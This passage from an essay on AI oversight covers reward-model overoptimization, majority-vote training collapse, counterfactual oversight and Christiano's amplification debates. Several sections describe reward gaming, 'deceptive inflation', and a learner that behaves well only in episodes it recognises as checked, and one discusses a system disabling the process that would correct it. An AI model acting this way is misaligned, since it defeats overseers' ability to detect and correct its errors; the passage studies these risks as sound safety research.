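Because the judge was unreliable, it was hard to decide how far to let the learner change. DPO penalises the learner for moving away from the original model, and a number called β sets the strength of the penalty. When one answer's reward is one point higher than another's, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by e^(1/β). Suppose a model gives the right answer 20 per cent of the time and a particular wrong answer the other 80 per cent. The table shows how often it would give the right answer after ideal training with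 two of the β values that Ye and colleagues tried.

| Penalty | Judge prefers the right answer | Judge prefers the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (β = 0.3) | 88% | 1% |
| Strong (β = 3) | 26% | 15% |

The strong penalty protects the model from a bad judge but prevents it from learning much from a good one. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. When the comparisons were unreliable, a weak penalty let the learner exploit the judge's mistakes, and a strong one kept it from unlearning the mistakes it had copied from the supervisor. Only a narrow range of penalties improved the learner.

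Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the same kind of comparison to decide what the learner should copy:

1. The learner trains on the supervisor's example answers.
2. The trained learner writes an alternative answer to each question.
3. The judge compares the alternative with the example, and the alternative replaces the example if the judge prefers it.
4. A new learner trains on the revised examples, and the process repeats.

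Suppose half of the original examples are right, the learner is right 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 30 per cent of the questions, and exactly one is right on 50 per cent. If the judge picks the right one in 70 per cent of those cases, 65 per cent of the revised examples will be right. A judge that chose at random would still raise the figure from 50 to 55 per cent, because it would replace some examples with the learner's more accurate answers. Real gains would be smaller, because a learner trained on the examples shares many of their mistakes.

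Refinement improved the learner more than DPO did in all four pairings. Ye and colleagues also tested refinement with people, who had limited time to write and compare answers to ordinary instructions for the 70-billion-parameter model. Refinement again improved on the original examples and outperformed DPO.

The results support Dai's preference for imitation when the judge is unreliable, although refinement still depends on ratings. Each round selects between only two answers to a question, so it exploits the judge's flaws only slightly, but many rounds together could select strongly for answers that the judge overrates. DPO is only one way to train on preferences, and the learners were older and smaller than current models. They were also stronger than their supervisors, whereas amplification is meant to produce an overseer stronger than the learner. If amplification succeeds, the conditions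 will be more like those in which DPO worked. Ought's human judges often made mistakes, however, which is a reason to plan for the possibility that it fails.

### Reasoning models in practice

When a program checks the final answer, many developers now prefer training by reward. Jason Wei, in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, describes this as accepted wisdom for mathematical word problems, where he considers RL better than supervised training on human-written solutions. He recommends imitation only at the start, until the model succeeds some of the time. After that, he thinks it should learn from its own attempts, because its strengths differ from people's. Wei offers this advice as a rule of thumb, without data, but it matches the lesson of the block tower example.

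Results were more mixed in the studies of reasoning models described earlier. GRPO did best on larger graph problems, but small models often gained more from copying a large model's reasoning. Imitation seems to work best when the learner can follow the teacher's method, and RL when the learner already succeeds often enough to produce successes to reinforce.

These comparisons mostly use mathematics and similar tasks, where a persuasive but wrong answer gets no reward. An amplified overseer reading a policy report could be persuaded by a wrong answer, so the advantage of RL on checkable problems may not carry over to such tasks. A direct test would train two copies of the same model using the same amplified system, one to imitate its answers and one with its ratings as reward, then have experts who took no part in the training examine the results.

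## Errors in the estimated reward

Even a perfect overseer can't prevent reward gaming by itself, because most rewards in semi-supervised RL come from an estimator. The estimator may be accurate on ordinary answers and right on average, but training favours the answers with the highest estimates, and many of those score highly because the estimator overrates them.

### Picking the best-looking answer

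Suppose X writes 100 answers to a question. Their true quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimator's error independently follows the same distribution. Each estimate is the sum of the two, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the highest estimate averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average each accounts for half of this. The answer with the highest estimate therefore has an expected true quality of about 1.8, and the estimator overrates it by about the same amount, even though its average error over all 100 answers is expected to be zero.

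Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If quality V and error Z are normal and independent with means of zero, an answer with an estimate of r̂ has an expected quality of

r̂ × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(Z))

Choosing from 10,000 answers instead of 100 raises the highest estimate to about 5.4 and the expected quality to 2.7. The estimate for the chosen answer is now 2.7 too high. With errors of this kind, stronger selection still improves the answer, but by less than the estimate suggests.

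Errors in the estimated reward become harmful when they grow as the learner moves away from the labelled examples. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better among the labelled examples, the estimator may learn that length is good in itself. The learner then writes answers longer than any the overseer has judged, and beyond some point the extra text makes them worse while the estimated reward keeps rising. In related experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen trained models give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

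### What random labels correct

The corrected reward described earlier removes this bias on average. Suppose X can end a transit report with either a careful list of uncertainties or a confident summary. The list is worth 1 and is estimated at 1, while the summary is worth 0.5 but is estimated at 1.5. Training on the estimates alone favours the summary, and more unlabelled episodes don't help, because each one repeats the same error. If the overseer judges a random 1 per cent of episodes and training uses the corrected reward, the summary earns its true value of 0.5 on average, so training favours the list.

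The correction may come late, though. There is a 37 per cent chance that 100 episodes will pass without a label, and in the meantime X becomes more likely to write confident summaries. Smaller training steps let more labels arrive before X changes much, but they slow training.

The correction also relies on training that averages the rewards, as RL does when it changes the model in proportion to each reward. It doesn't work for a method that generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest corrected reward, because that method would select for noise in the correction instead of errors in the estimate. At a labelling rate of 1 per cent, an answer that the estimator underrated by 0.5 gains 50 points if the overseer happens to judge it, so it wins almost regardless of its quality.

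### Evidence the learner can change

Christiano's 2016 post on semi-supervised RL includes some deliberately hard cases. In one, the learner can alter a displayed score. A game might show the score on screen but have a bug that lets the player change the digits without scoring. Until the learner finds the bug, the display matches the true score in every labelled episode, so the estimator learns to rely on it completely.

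Once the learner has found the bug, a few labelled episodes with a high displayed score and a low true score can reveal the problem. If the estimator has a recording of the whole game, it can learn to recognize the bug and continue to use the display in other games. If it has only the final screen, it can't tell whether the bug altered the score, so it can no longer rely on the display even for games played without the bug.

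In the AXRP podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), Emmons calls a similar behaviour deceptive inflation. His example is a child who is supposed to clean the house but wants to go out and play, so sweeps some of the debris under the couch. The house then looks cleaner to the parents than it is. Emmons's formal definition compares the behaviour with a reference policy, which represents what would otherwise have happened.

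Christiano also considers evidence that takes effort to observe. Suppose a cleaning robot can move the couch and photograph the floor behind it, but this takes five minutes. The photograph would help the estimator, but the robot is rewarded for clean rooms and could spend those five minutes cleaning. Training on estimates alone can also reward the robot for avoiding the evidence. If half of all rooms are clean and the estimator predicts 0.5 when there is no photograph, a robot that has left a mess gets a higher estimated reward by not taking one. With labelled episodes, the estimator should gradually learn to predict a lower reward when the photograph is missing.

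The corrected reward removes the incentive to hide a mess, but it gives no incentive to take photographs, because photographs make the reward less noisy without raising its average. The designer would have to require the photograph or add a small reward for taking it. Similarly, a model writing a transit report would have no incentive to check its passenger forecast with a second calculation, which would take time it could spend on the rest of the report.

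In the remaining case, the learner enters a new context in which the old estimate fails. An estimator trained only on bus networks might have learned that more departures mean a better service. This could be badly wrong for ferries, which may be unable to dock more than twice an hour. If 1 per cent of the tasks involve ferries and the overseer judges one episode in 1,000, then 100,000 episodes will include about 1,000 ferry plans and one ferry label. The corrected reward is still right on average, but for ferries it depends on a single judgement multiplied by 1,000. The learner would probably train on hundreds of wrong estimates before a judgement corrected them.

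### When true performance fell

Gao and colleagues studied training that relies on estimated rewards alone. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward, so the overseer was correct by definition. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the results, and used those models' estimates to train versions of GPT-3. The true reward rose at first and later fell, while the estimated reward kept rising.

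For RL, the change in true reward closely followed

R = d(α − β log d)

where d measures how far the trained model has moved from the original (it is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions). α describes how much the estimate helps at first, and β how quickly its errors take over. R is highest when log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero when log d = α/β. True performance therefore peaks at 37 per cent of the distance at which the whole gain disappears, and nothing in the estimated reward marks that point.

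Larger reward models had a smaller β, so performance peaked later and higher. More labels generally helped too, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but going over the same comparisons four times did not. A penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping training early.

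These were GPT-3 models, which Gao and colleagues thought were too weak to manipulate the estimator on purpose, so a more capable learner might not follow the formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later researchers also found the same rise and fall in methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model.

Training on majority votes has a similar problem, because the most common answer is only an estimate of the right one. The successful experiments described earlier used small sets of questions. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for longer on 17,398 competition problems. At first it improved about as fast as a model trained with the true answers. Its accuracy on other tests peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps of 16 problems each, before it had seen every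 problem once, and then collapsed. The model trained with true answers continued to improve gradually.

The collapse coincided with a sudden rise in the model's reward. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earns the maximum reward because all the attempts agree. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that for a single question, training on the majority vote eventually makes the most likely answer certain, whether or not it is right. Across thousands of questions, giving the same answer to all of them is an even easier way to make the attempts agree.

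The damage can take other forms. In the experiments of *Co-rewarding* (2025), majority voting also led the model to a consistent wrong answer, but the reasoning before it stayed mostly orderly, and performance on programming and general-knowledge tests hardly changed. Rewarding confidence instead concentrated the model's probability on a small set of tokens. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, confidence rewards eventually caused collapse in every setting. Majority voting improved only the models with extra mathematical training. A general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after 500 steps.

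Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

- They set aside 1 per cent of the problems, with true answers, and stopped training when accuracy on those problems peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same step.
- They took the majority votes once, from the original model, and kept those labels fixed. Training was more stable and performance was comparable.
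- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. The model was still improving after three passes through them, even when the selection used only how strongly the original votes agreed.

He and colleagues conclude that when collapse occurs depends much more on the original model than on engineering choices. The easy problems fit this explanation, since the model's most common answers to them were more often right to begin with. He and colleagues also suggest using the number of steps before collapse as a low-compute way to predict how much a model would gain from RL with true rewards.

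### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why voting works even when many of the votes are wrong. Each training step combines the changes from every question in the batch, and at practical batch sizes a question's own reward accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in its answers. If 100 wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions, their combined push is only about ten times as large as that of one label, compared with 100 times if they all push the same way.

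Wilson and colleagues compared the average training step under various rewards with the step under true labels. The table gives the cosine of the angle between the two steps for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model at the start of training. A value of 1 means the steps point in the same direction, and values slightly above 1 are due to sampling error.

| Reward | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.997 |
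| True labels, 20% reversed at random | 1.011 |
| True labels, 20% reversed according to length | 0.287 |
| True labels, 31% reversed according to length | −0.129 |
| A learned reward model | 0.982 |
| The model's own confidence | 0.902 |
| Length of the answer | −0.415 |

Random label errors did no measurable harm to the direction, but the same share of errors that consistently favoured short answers nearly destroyed it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports a compatible result from full training runs in which correct answers were replaced with the model's most frequent wrong ones. Most models tolerated 30 per cent wrong labels, and Qwen models up to 70 per cent in mathematics and science.

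A reward estimator's errors are more likely to be the harmful kind, because an estimator that overrates long or confident answers does so on every question. The learned reward model in the table was only about 11 degrees off, which is hardly noticeable in one step. But over thousands of steps the learner can move far in that direction, and the estimator may become less accurate as it does.

Majority votes aren't safe in the long run either. Wilson and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for only 20 steps, far fewer than the hundreds after which other models collapsed. Over the nine steps they examined, errors already accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Training with true labels raised the share of 500 test problems on which the most common of 64 answers was right from 74.7 to 84.5 per cent, while training with votes raised it only to 77.2 per cent. They also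 found that fixed votes from the original model provided much less of the useful change than fresh votes, although they were nearly as accurate. Keeping the labels fixed may therefore make training more stable but learning slower, even though Shafayat and colleagues saw little loss from it.

### Episodes that must look alike

Random labels correct the estimates only if the learner behaves the same way in labelled and unlabelled episodes. Suppose it can recognize the 1 per cent of episodes that the overseer will judge. It earns a true reward of 0.9 in those, but in the rest it produces output that the estimator also rates at 0.9 and whose true reward is 0.2. Every label then matches the estimate, so the correction is zero, although the true average reward is about 0.21.

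Choosing which episodes to label only after they have finished prevents this. Christiano calls the procedure counterfactual oversight. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, on Arbital, he argues that if the learner can't predict which episodes will be labelled, nothing it observes can distinguish them from the rest. Good average behaviour in the labelled episodes is then evidence of good average behaviour in all of them, subject to sampling error.

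An apparently harmless routine can break this guarantee. If an overseer works only on weekdays, a learner with access to the date could behave differently on Saturdays, when no episodes are judged. Test tasks may also be tidier than real users' questions. Researchers have found signs that some language models behave differently when they identify a situation as a test.

The guarantee also ends when labelling stops. If developers label episodes only during training, the system could in principle recognize every later episode as unlabelled. Christiano recommends continuing to label a small fraction of cases after deployment and updating the model. He considers the full procedure excessive for most present systems and doubts that anyone will need a cryptographically secure random number generator to choose the cases. He describes it mainly to show that a solution requiring fairly little effort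 exists if the problem becomes severe.

### What the remedies cost

Random checks are the only remedy here that can find an error nobody suspected. If a trick appears in 1 per cent of episodes, 300 random labels have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example. At an hour per label, that takes 300 hours of the overseer's time, and rarer tricks take proportionally more. Deciding when to stop training can take fewer labels. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 per cent of the problems, about 174. One attempt at each would measure an accuracy of 30 per cent to within about seven percentage points, which is enough to notice a collapse but not a slow decline. Stopping early also gives up later gains. On the competition problems, the model trained on votes reached about 75 per cent of the final performance of the model trained with true answers.

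Requesting labels where the estimator is uncertain uses the overseer's time more selectively, but these cases are often hard and take longer to judge. This method also misses confident mistakes, such as those about the altered game score, so the overseer still has to spend some time on random checks that usually find no errors.

Several estimators can be trained on the same labels, so adding more mostly takes extra computation. In the example with 100 answers, averaging four estimators with independent errors would raise the expected quality of the best-looking answer from 1.8 to 2.2, compared with 2.5 for perfect estimates. But estimators trained on the same labels tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, averaging four would give only about 2.0, and adding more could not raise it above about 2.05. Disagreement between estimators can still show where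 to request labels, except when they all overrate the same thing.

The estimator also needs new labels as the learner changes. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit of dividing training into k rounds and training a new reward model for each. If their formula holds in every round, the final true reward rises by

βd log k

Going from one round to ten therefore helps as much as going from ten to 100. They didn't test this, and the formula must stop holding when the rounds become very short. The new labels also don't prevent selection from favouring random errors, as in the example with 100 answers, because every new estimator has its own random errors.

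Each round needs enough comparisons to train on. Dividing 10,000 comparisons among ten rounds leaves 1,000 for each, fewer than Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to become useful. The developer can reuse comparisons from earlier rounds, but these help least with the new kinds of answer that made relabelling necessary.

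## How errors carry over from round to round

In each round of ALBA, copies of the last learner help to judge the new one. A fault that survives training can therefore distort the next learner's rewards, and through them every later learner. Christiano's argument that alignment can survive this process works by induction. It starts with a person as the first overseer and relies on two lemmas:

1. The oversight lemma: if an overseer is aligned and more capable than the learner, training on its judgements produces an aligned learner.
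2. The bootstrapping lemma: if a learner is aligned, many copies of it can form a system that is also aligned and more capable than one copy.

An aligned system, in Christiano's sense, tries its best to do what people want, though it may fail through lack of skill. If both lemmas hold, the person produces an aligned learner, copies of that learner form an aligned overseer, and so on for any number of rounds. But both lemmas have to hold in every round. If each step had a 99 per cent chance of preserving alignment, the chance of preserving it through ten rounds of two steps each would be about 82 per cent.

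### Whether "aligned" keeps its meaning

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, doubts that a system can become more capable while staying aligned in the same sense. In *ALBA*, a critique named after the proposal, he imagines a reward that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances. Each learner passes this reward on unchanged to the next. Eventually one learner is powerful enough to create extraordinary circumstances, where the reward and human happiness no longer match, and it pursues the reward with probably disastrous results. It is hard to say when the system stopped being aligned, because its goal never changed. One could blame the powerful learner, an earlier one, or even the person at the start.

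For example, a reward for short commutes does little harm in a system that can only adjust timetables, but a system that could also decide where people live might move everyone next door to their workplace.

Christiano replied that the objection fails if "aligned" means trying to do what people want. A system that chose a reward clearly against human interests, such as one that took away people's control over their situation, would not be trying to do what they want. Trying to help also doesn't require a complete account of human values. Christiano said he could try his best to help someone, even an alien, without knowing what they really wanted.

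This answers the question of definition, since a system that asks residents before moving them is recognizably trying to help, however powerful it is. It remains unclear whether training can in practice produce a system that keeps trying to help in situations unlike any it has met. Christiano treats that as a general problem of making machine learning reliable, separate from the choice of reward. Armstrong disagreed because he thought ALBA would be needlessly complicated if there were nothing wrong with the reward. Another commenter expected people to notice a bad reward only after its effects had appeared. Christiano accepted that his concept of alignment was a likely point of failure for the whole approach.

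### Aligned parts and an aligned whole

Well-behaved copies are also not enough for the bootstrapping lemma to hold. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a critique of Christiano's approach by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky pointed out that good people could each carry out one small step of a huge computation without knowing its purpose, in which case their goodness would not influence the result.

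Christiano agreed. He thinks misalignment comes from specific kinds of optimization, such as searching for whatever scores highest on a flawed measure, so his argument depends on how the copies work together. He hopes to start with weak systems that do no harmful optimization, then combine them without introducing any.

Christiano's post *Universality and security amplification* shows how a group of copies could introduce an error by accident. The copies in his example are corrigible, which generally means they help people notice and correct their mistakes. For a system that communicates by text, Christiano takes this to mean being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions. Suppose one copy answers the question "What does the user want?" with a description of the user's values, and another works out which action would best serve those values. Both answers are helpful,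 but the group is now optimizing for a description that may be wrong, and nobody has checked it with the user.

Christiano concludes that the person asking the questions can't rely on common sense alone and has to know which kinds of optimization cause trouble. He considers this an important unsolved theoretical problem.

### How a rare fault spreads

Sparse labels often miss rare faults. Suppose the learner does something badly wrong in one of every 10,000 episodes, and the overseer labels 1 per cent of episodes at random. Over 100,000 episodes the fault occurs about ten times, but the overseer has only about a 10 per cent chance of labelling at least one of those episodes. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 30,000 labels, or 3 million episodes at this rate.

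Seeing the fault once may not remove it either. If rewards range from zero to one, eliminating the fault raises the average reward by at most 0.0001, so the training signal to remove it is weak. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues more generally that training for good average performance may not control the probability of rare but very harmful events.

The fault becomes more common when the learner joins the next overseer. Suppose this overseer asks copies of the learner 100 questions for each judgement, and one faulty answer spoils the judgement. The overseer then fails with probability

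1 − 0.9999^100

which is about 1 per cent. If the next learner fails at that rate, the overseer built from it fails with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Christiano warned of this effect in 2016. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, illustrates his warning with a model that misbehaves 1 per cent of the time, so that a combination of ten decisions fails 9.6 per cent of the time.

The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that faults are independent, that nothing corrects them, and that each learner inherits its overseer's full failure rate. H might, for example, notice that one answer contradicts the other 99.

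Whether the learner inherits its overseer's failure rate depends partly on how it is trained. A learner that copies its overseer exactly will also copy the failures. Christiano notes that if the overseer instead supplies a reward and fails at random 1 per cent of the time, the expected reward changes by only 0.01, so the learner should still avoid very bad actions. But this protection depends on the failures being random. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* observes that when a learned overseer provides the feedback, exploiting that overseer is part of the training objective.

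### An overseer that fails on purpose

Richard Möhn tried to measure how failure rates change in practice. *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes his Christiano-funded plan to test whether amplification needs a separate procedure for correcting errors. Möhn adapted Christiano and colleagues' 2018 code so that the overseer sometimes gave wrong answers, then trained a very small model on easy permutation puzzles.

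The learner, X, became more reliable than the amplified system it was learning from. In the original experiments, where H never made a mistake, X was slightly less accurate than the amplified system.

A likely explanation is that random errors are hard to learn. If the overseer answers a question correctly 99 times out of 100 and its mistakes follow no pattern, a model trained to predict its answer does best by giving the correct one every time. Distillation then removes these errors. It would not remove a mistake the overseer always makes on a certain kind of question, because the model can learn to predict that mistake too.

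Möhn found this result encouraging, but his other findings either confirmed what he already understood about the code or were useless because of his own errors. He planned to repeat the work with reinforcement learning, where the overseer's failures would affect the reward. He left alignment research in 2020, and his project's documents analyse how to build that version but contain no results from it.

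### Voting among copies

Christiano's name for the deliberate repair is reliability amplification, which means combining copies of a system that usually works into one that fails much less often. The simplest way is to ask three copies the same question and take the majority answer. If each is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and wrong answers always agree, the majority is wrong with probability

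3ε² − 2ε³

For an error rate of 1 per cent, this gives about 0.03 per cent.

The table shows the earlier example with the vote added. Each overseer asks 100 questions, a single wrong answer makes its judgement wrong, and the next learner fails at the same rate as the overseer.

| Learner's initial error rate | Method | First overseer fails | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | One copy per question | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
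| 0.01% | Majority of three | 0.0003% | Less than 0.000001% | Almost never |
| 1% | Majority of three | 2.9% | 22% | Almost 100% |

Voting removes errors faster than the 100 questions add them only if the error rate is below about one in 300. Above that rate, errors still come to dominate, but more slowly. Christiano argues more generally that amplification multiplies a small error rate by a roughly constant factor, while an ideal vote roughly squares it, so the error rate falls overall if it starts low enough.

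For long written answers, which rarely match, Christiano suggests that the three copies talk for a while and each propose an answer. Every copy then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the system picks at random from those with the most votes. If one copy is bad, the other two have to recognize each other's proposals as good, and sometimes they can't. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, each copy picks at random, and copies with different good answers can't agree. Then nothing distinguishes the bad answer, and the failure rate stays at 1 per cent.

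Choosing between copies is harder when a task requires a series of decisions. If three copies have different plans for rebuilding a station, choosing one copy's first step commits the group to that copy's plan. If that copy fails halfway through, the others may not know how to continue, so they need to agree on a plan that any of them could finish. The scheme also assumes that a bad copy is no smarter than the good ones, since a much smarter one could steer the choice without the others noticing.

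All this discussion leaves less time for the question itself, so reliability amplification makes the system less capable. Let Δ be the capability it loses and R the factor by which its error rate falls. Let Δ′ be the capability that ordinary amplification adds and R′ the factor by which it raises the error rate. Repeating both steps can improve the system without making it less reliable if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

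If amplification multiplies errors by 100 and a round of voting divides them by 10, each amplification needs two rounds of voting to offset it, so it must add more capability than those two rounds remove. Christiano thought this was plausible but far from certain. If reliability amplification didn't work well, he wrote, cascading failures could be fatal to the attempt to build a powerful aligned system from weaker ones.

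### Errors that every copy makes

Voting does not correct errors that the copies share. Suppose each copy is wrong on 1 per cent of questions, and a tenth of those errors come from a misunderstanding common to all the copies. The answer will then be wrong at least 0.1 per cent of the time, however many copies vote. Over 100 questions, that gives the overseer a failure rate of about 10 per cent. The shared portion could easily be larger, since copies of one model have the same blind spots.

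Christiano distinguishes chance failures from "attacks", inputs that reliably make a copy misbehave. If a clever argument persuades one copy of a person to sabotage the group, showing it to ten copies will persuade all ten.

His proposed defence, security amplification, is the plan to show each copy only a little text, which Eric Langlois criticized in his prize entry. To make the plan more precise, Christiano imagines a person choosing questions at random by a mixture of harmless methods, and defines the complexity of a question Q as

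k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

where μ(Q) is the probability that the person would come up with Q. A subquestion is usually less complex than the question it came from, because many different questions could have led to it. "When did this happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu. If the simplest attack is more complex than any of the final pieces, a group that handles only those pieces is harder to attack than a person.

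Christiano calculated that ten people could write about 2 million questions a year to search for attacks. He expected that if they concentrated on suspicious questions, they would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10^8 random questions would contain no attack on a careful person, but quite unsafe assuming this for 10^30. These are guesses, and he was sure that his definition of complexity was not the right one.

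### Searching for catastrophes

Developers can look for a fault instead of waiting for random labels to reveal it. In *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that it must not happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

During training, a judge can examine any record of observations and actions, including invented ones, and decide whether it is catastrophic. A record counts as catastrophic only if the learner made a terrible decision in a situation it could reasonably be expected to handle. The judge can't help during real episodes because there is no time to review each action. For weak systems the judge could be a person, but for stronger ones Christiano wants a team of people and AI systems that is more capable than the learner.

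With unlimited computing power, a developer could test the learner in every possible environment before each real episode, and train it with a reward of −1 on every catastrophe. Christiano says it is easy to prove that this process ends if the learner is competent. But the number of environments grows exponentially, so he replaces the full search with a game:

1. A second model, the adversary, invents the learner's surroundings while the learner chooses its actions.
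2. If the result is catastrophic, the learner trains on it with a reward of −1, the adversary gets +1, and the testing starts again.
3. If it isn't, the adversary gets −1 and tries again.
4. After the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row, the learner starts a real episode.

This is a form of adversarial training, and it could reduce the number of labels needed to find a rare fault. If the adversary made the fault from the earlier example occur in one episode in 100 instead of one in 10,000, a 95 per cent chance of finding it would require about 300 labels, compared with about 30,000 under random sampling.

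In adversarial training, an adversary's failure to find a catastrophe doesn't show that none exists. Christiano supposes, for illustration, that finding the Nth kind of failure takes 2^N seconds. A year's search would then find about 24 kinds, and a second year would add only one. The real world is much more varied than any training process, so the next kind might occur there by accident. He thought that adversarial training had serious problems and could not work alone.

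In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried the approach with language models. They distinguish low-stakes settings, where good average performance is enough, from high-stakes ones, where the worst failures matter. Their training roughly doubled the effort people needed to find new failures. One reader had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude and doubted that a doubling made the models substantially more robust.

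Christiano also hoped to use formal verification and tools for looking inside models. Both would give the adversary an easier job than guessing inputs, but verification needs a precise specification of unacceptable behaviour. An amplified overseer might serve as that specification, although consulting it often enough could require a lot of resources.

### Imperfect copies of people

Yudkowsky thought that exact imitation would avoid much of this. Suppose developers train a system to write a program that solves Rubik's cubes. They can easily test whether the program works, but no simple test would rule out every unwanted behavior, such as using the computer's memory chips to transmit secret phone signals. A system that exactly imitated a trustworthy programmer would not add such behavior, because the programmer wouldn't.

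Yudkowsky did not know how quickly this guarantee weakens as the copy becomes less exact. A copy of Christiano that was slightly less intelligent but otherwise identical would probably be safe. But a copy that merely passed for him in conversation could still do anything that the people talking to it couldn't detect. Close imitation can also require more ability than the original has. People are much smarter than pocket calculators, yet they can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky therefore expected that a system able to copy a person closely enough would already be powerful and dangerous.

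Amplification then requires copying groups that are themselves made of copies. Yudkowsky wanted evidence that people's good qualities would survive both levels of imperfect copying, and he used a calculation to show how hard a hidden fault could be to find. In his example, the copies exchange a quadrillion messages, and a faulty model gives each of a billion messages a one-in-a-million chance of being replaced with something harmful. On average, 1,000 harmful messages get through. Yet comparing the model's predictions with a million messages from real people, each of whom has thought for a day, reduces the odds that the model is honest by a factor of only about 2.7. Christiano thought that a cleverer method could need only a small, fixed number of comparisons for each faulty model.

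His main answer was that he had never relied on exact imitation, which he also considered implausible. The copies can make many mistakes, as long as they are the mistakes of a less capable helper and not those of a system pursuing a different goal. To ensure this, he would depend on an overseer that can see how the learner reached its answer, and on methods for preventing the worst failures. He called both problems hard, and said that if either proved impossible to solve, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

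### Whether corrigibility survives repetition

Yudkowsky also doubted that a corrigible system would stay corrigible as it became more intelligent. He compared the task to building a superintelligence that believes 51 is prime but is otherwise sane. Such a mind could exist, but almost any improvement in its reasoning would tend to expose the mistake, since 51 is 3 × 17. He thought deferring to people was similarly unnatural for a capable mind, so examples of deferential behaviour would probably not teach it lastingly. He also expected training to leave strange exceptions, and a learner with such exceptions would be a poor judge of the next learner.

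Christiano thought the target was wider than this. In his view, the learner has to stay well clear of irreversible failures, such as disabling the process that would correct it, but it doesn't have to reproduce an exact pattern of deference, because further training can fix other errors. He compared alignment to cryptography, where a working program can use longer keys as computers get faster without being redesigned. He put the chance that alignment would scale this smoothly at more than a third, and thought Yudkowsky was over 90 per cent confident that it wouldn't.

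Another researcher objected that avoiding catastrophe can't be a separate, easier goal when a system helps with something as large as preventing a nuclear war. Many small decisions, each harmless alone, could all be wrong in the same direction. Christiano would generally leave it to the overseer to account for such combined effects, so the result again depends on the overseer's judgement.

A participant in the same discussions found a related gap in the induction. An overseer that performs well on average might still miss the fault in the particular learner it has to approve. Christiano's solution is to devote about half of the overseer's work to searching for inputs on which the current learner would behave badly, so that an overseer that kept failing at this would no longer perform well on average. The participant asked what would happen if the check worked for 99 of every 100 versions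 of the learner, since the remaining one could still be harmful. Christiano answered that developers could freeze a version that seemed sound and test it for much longer before relying on it.
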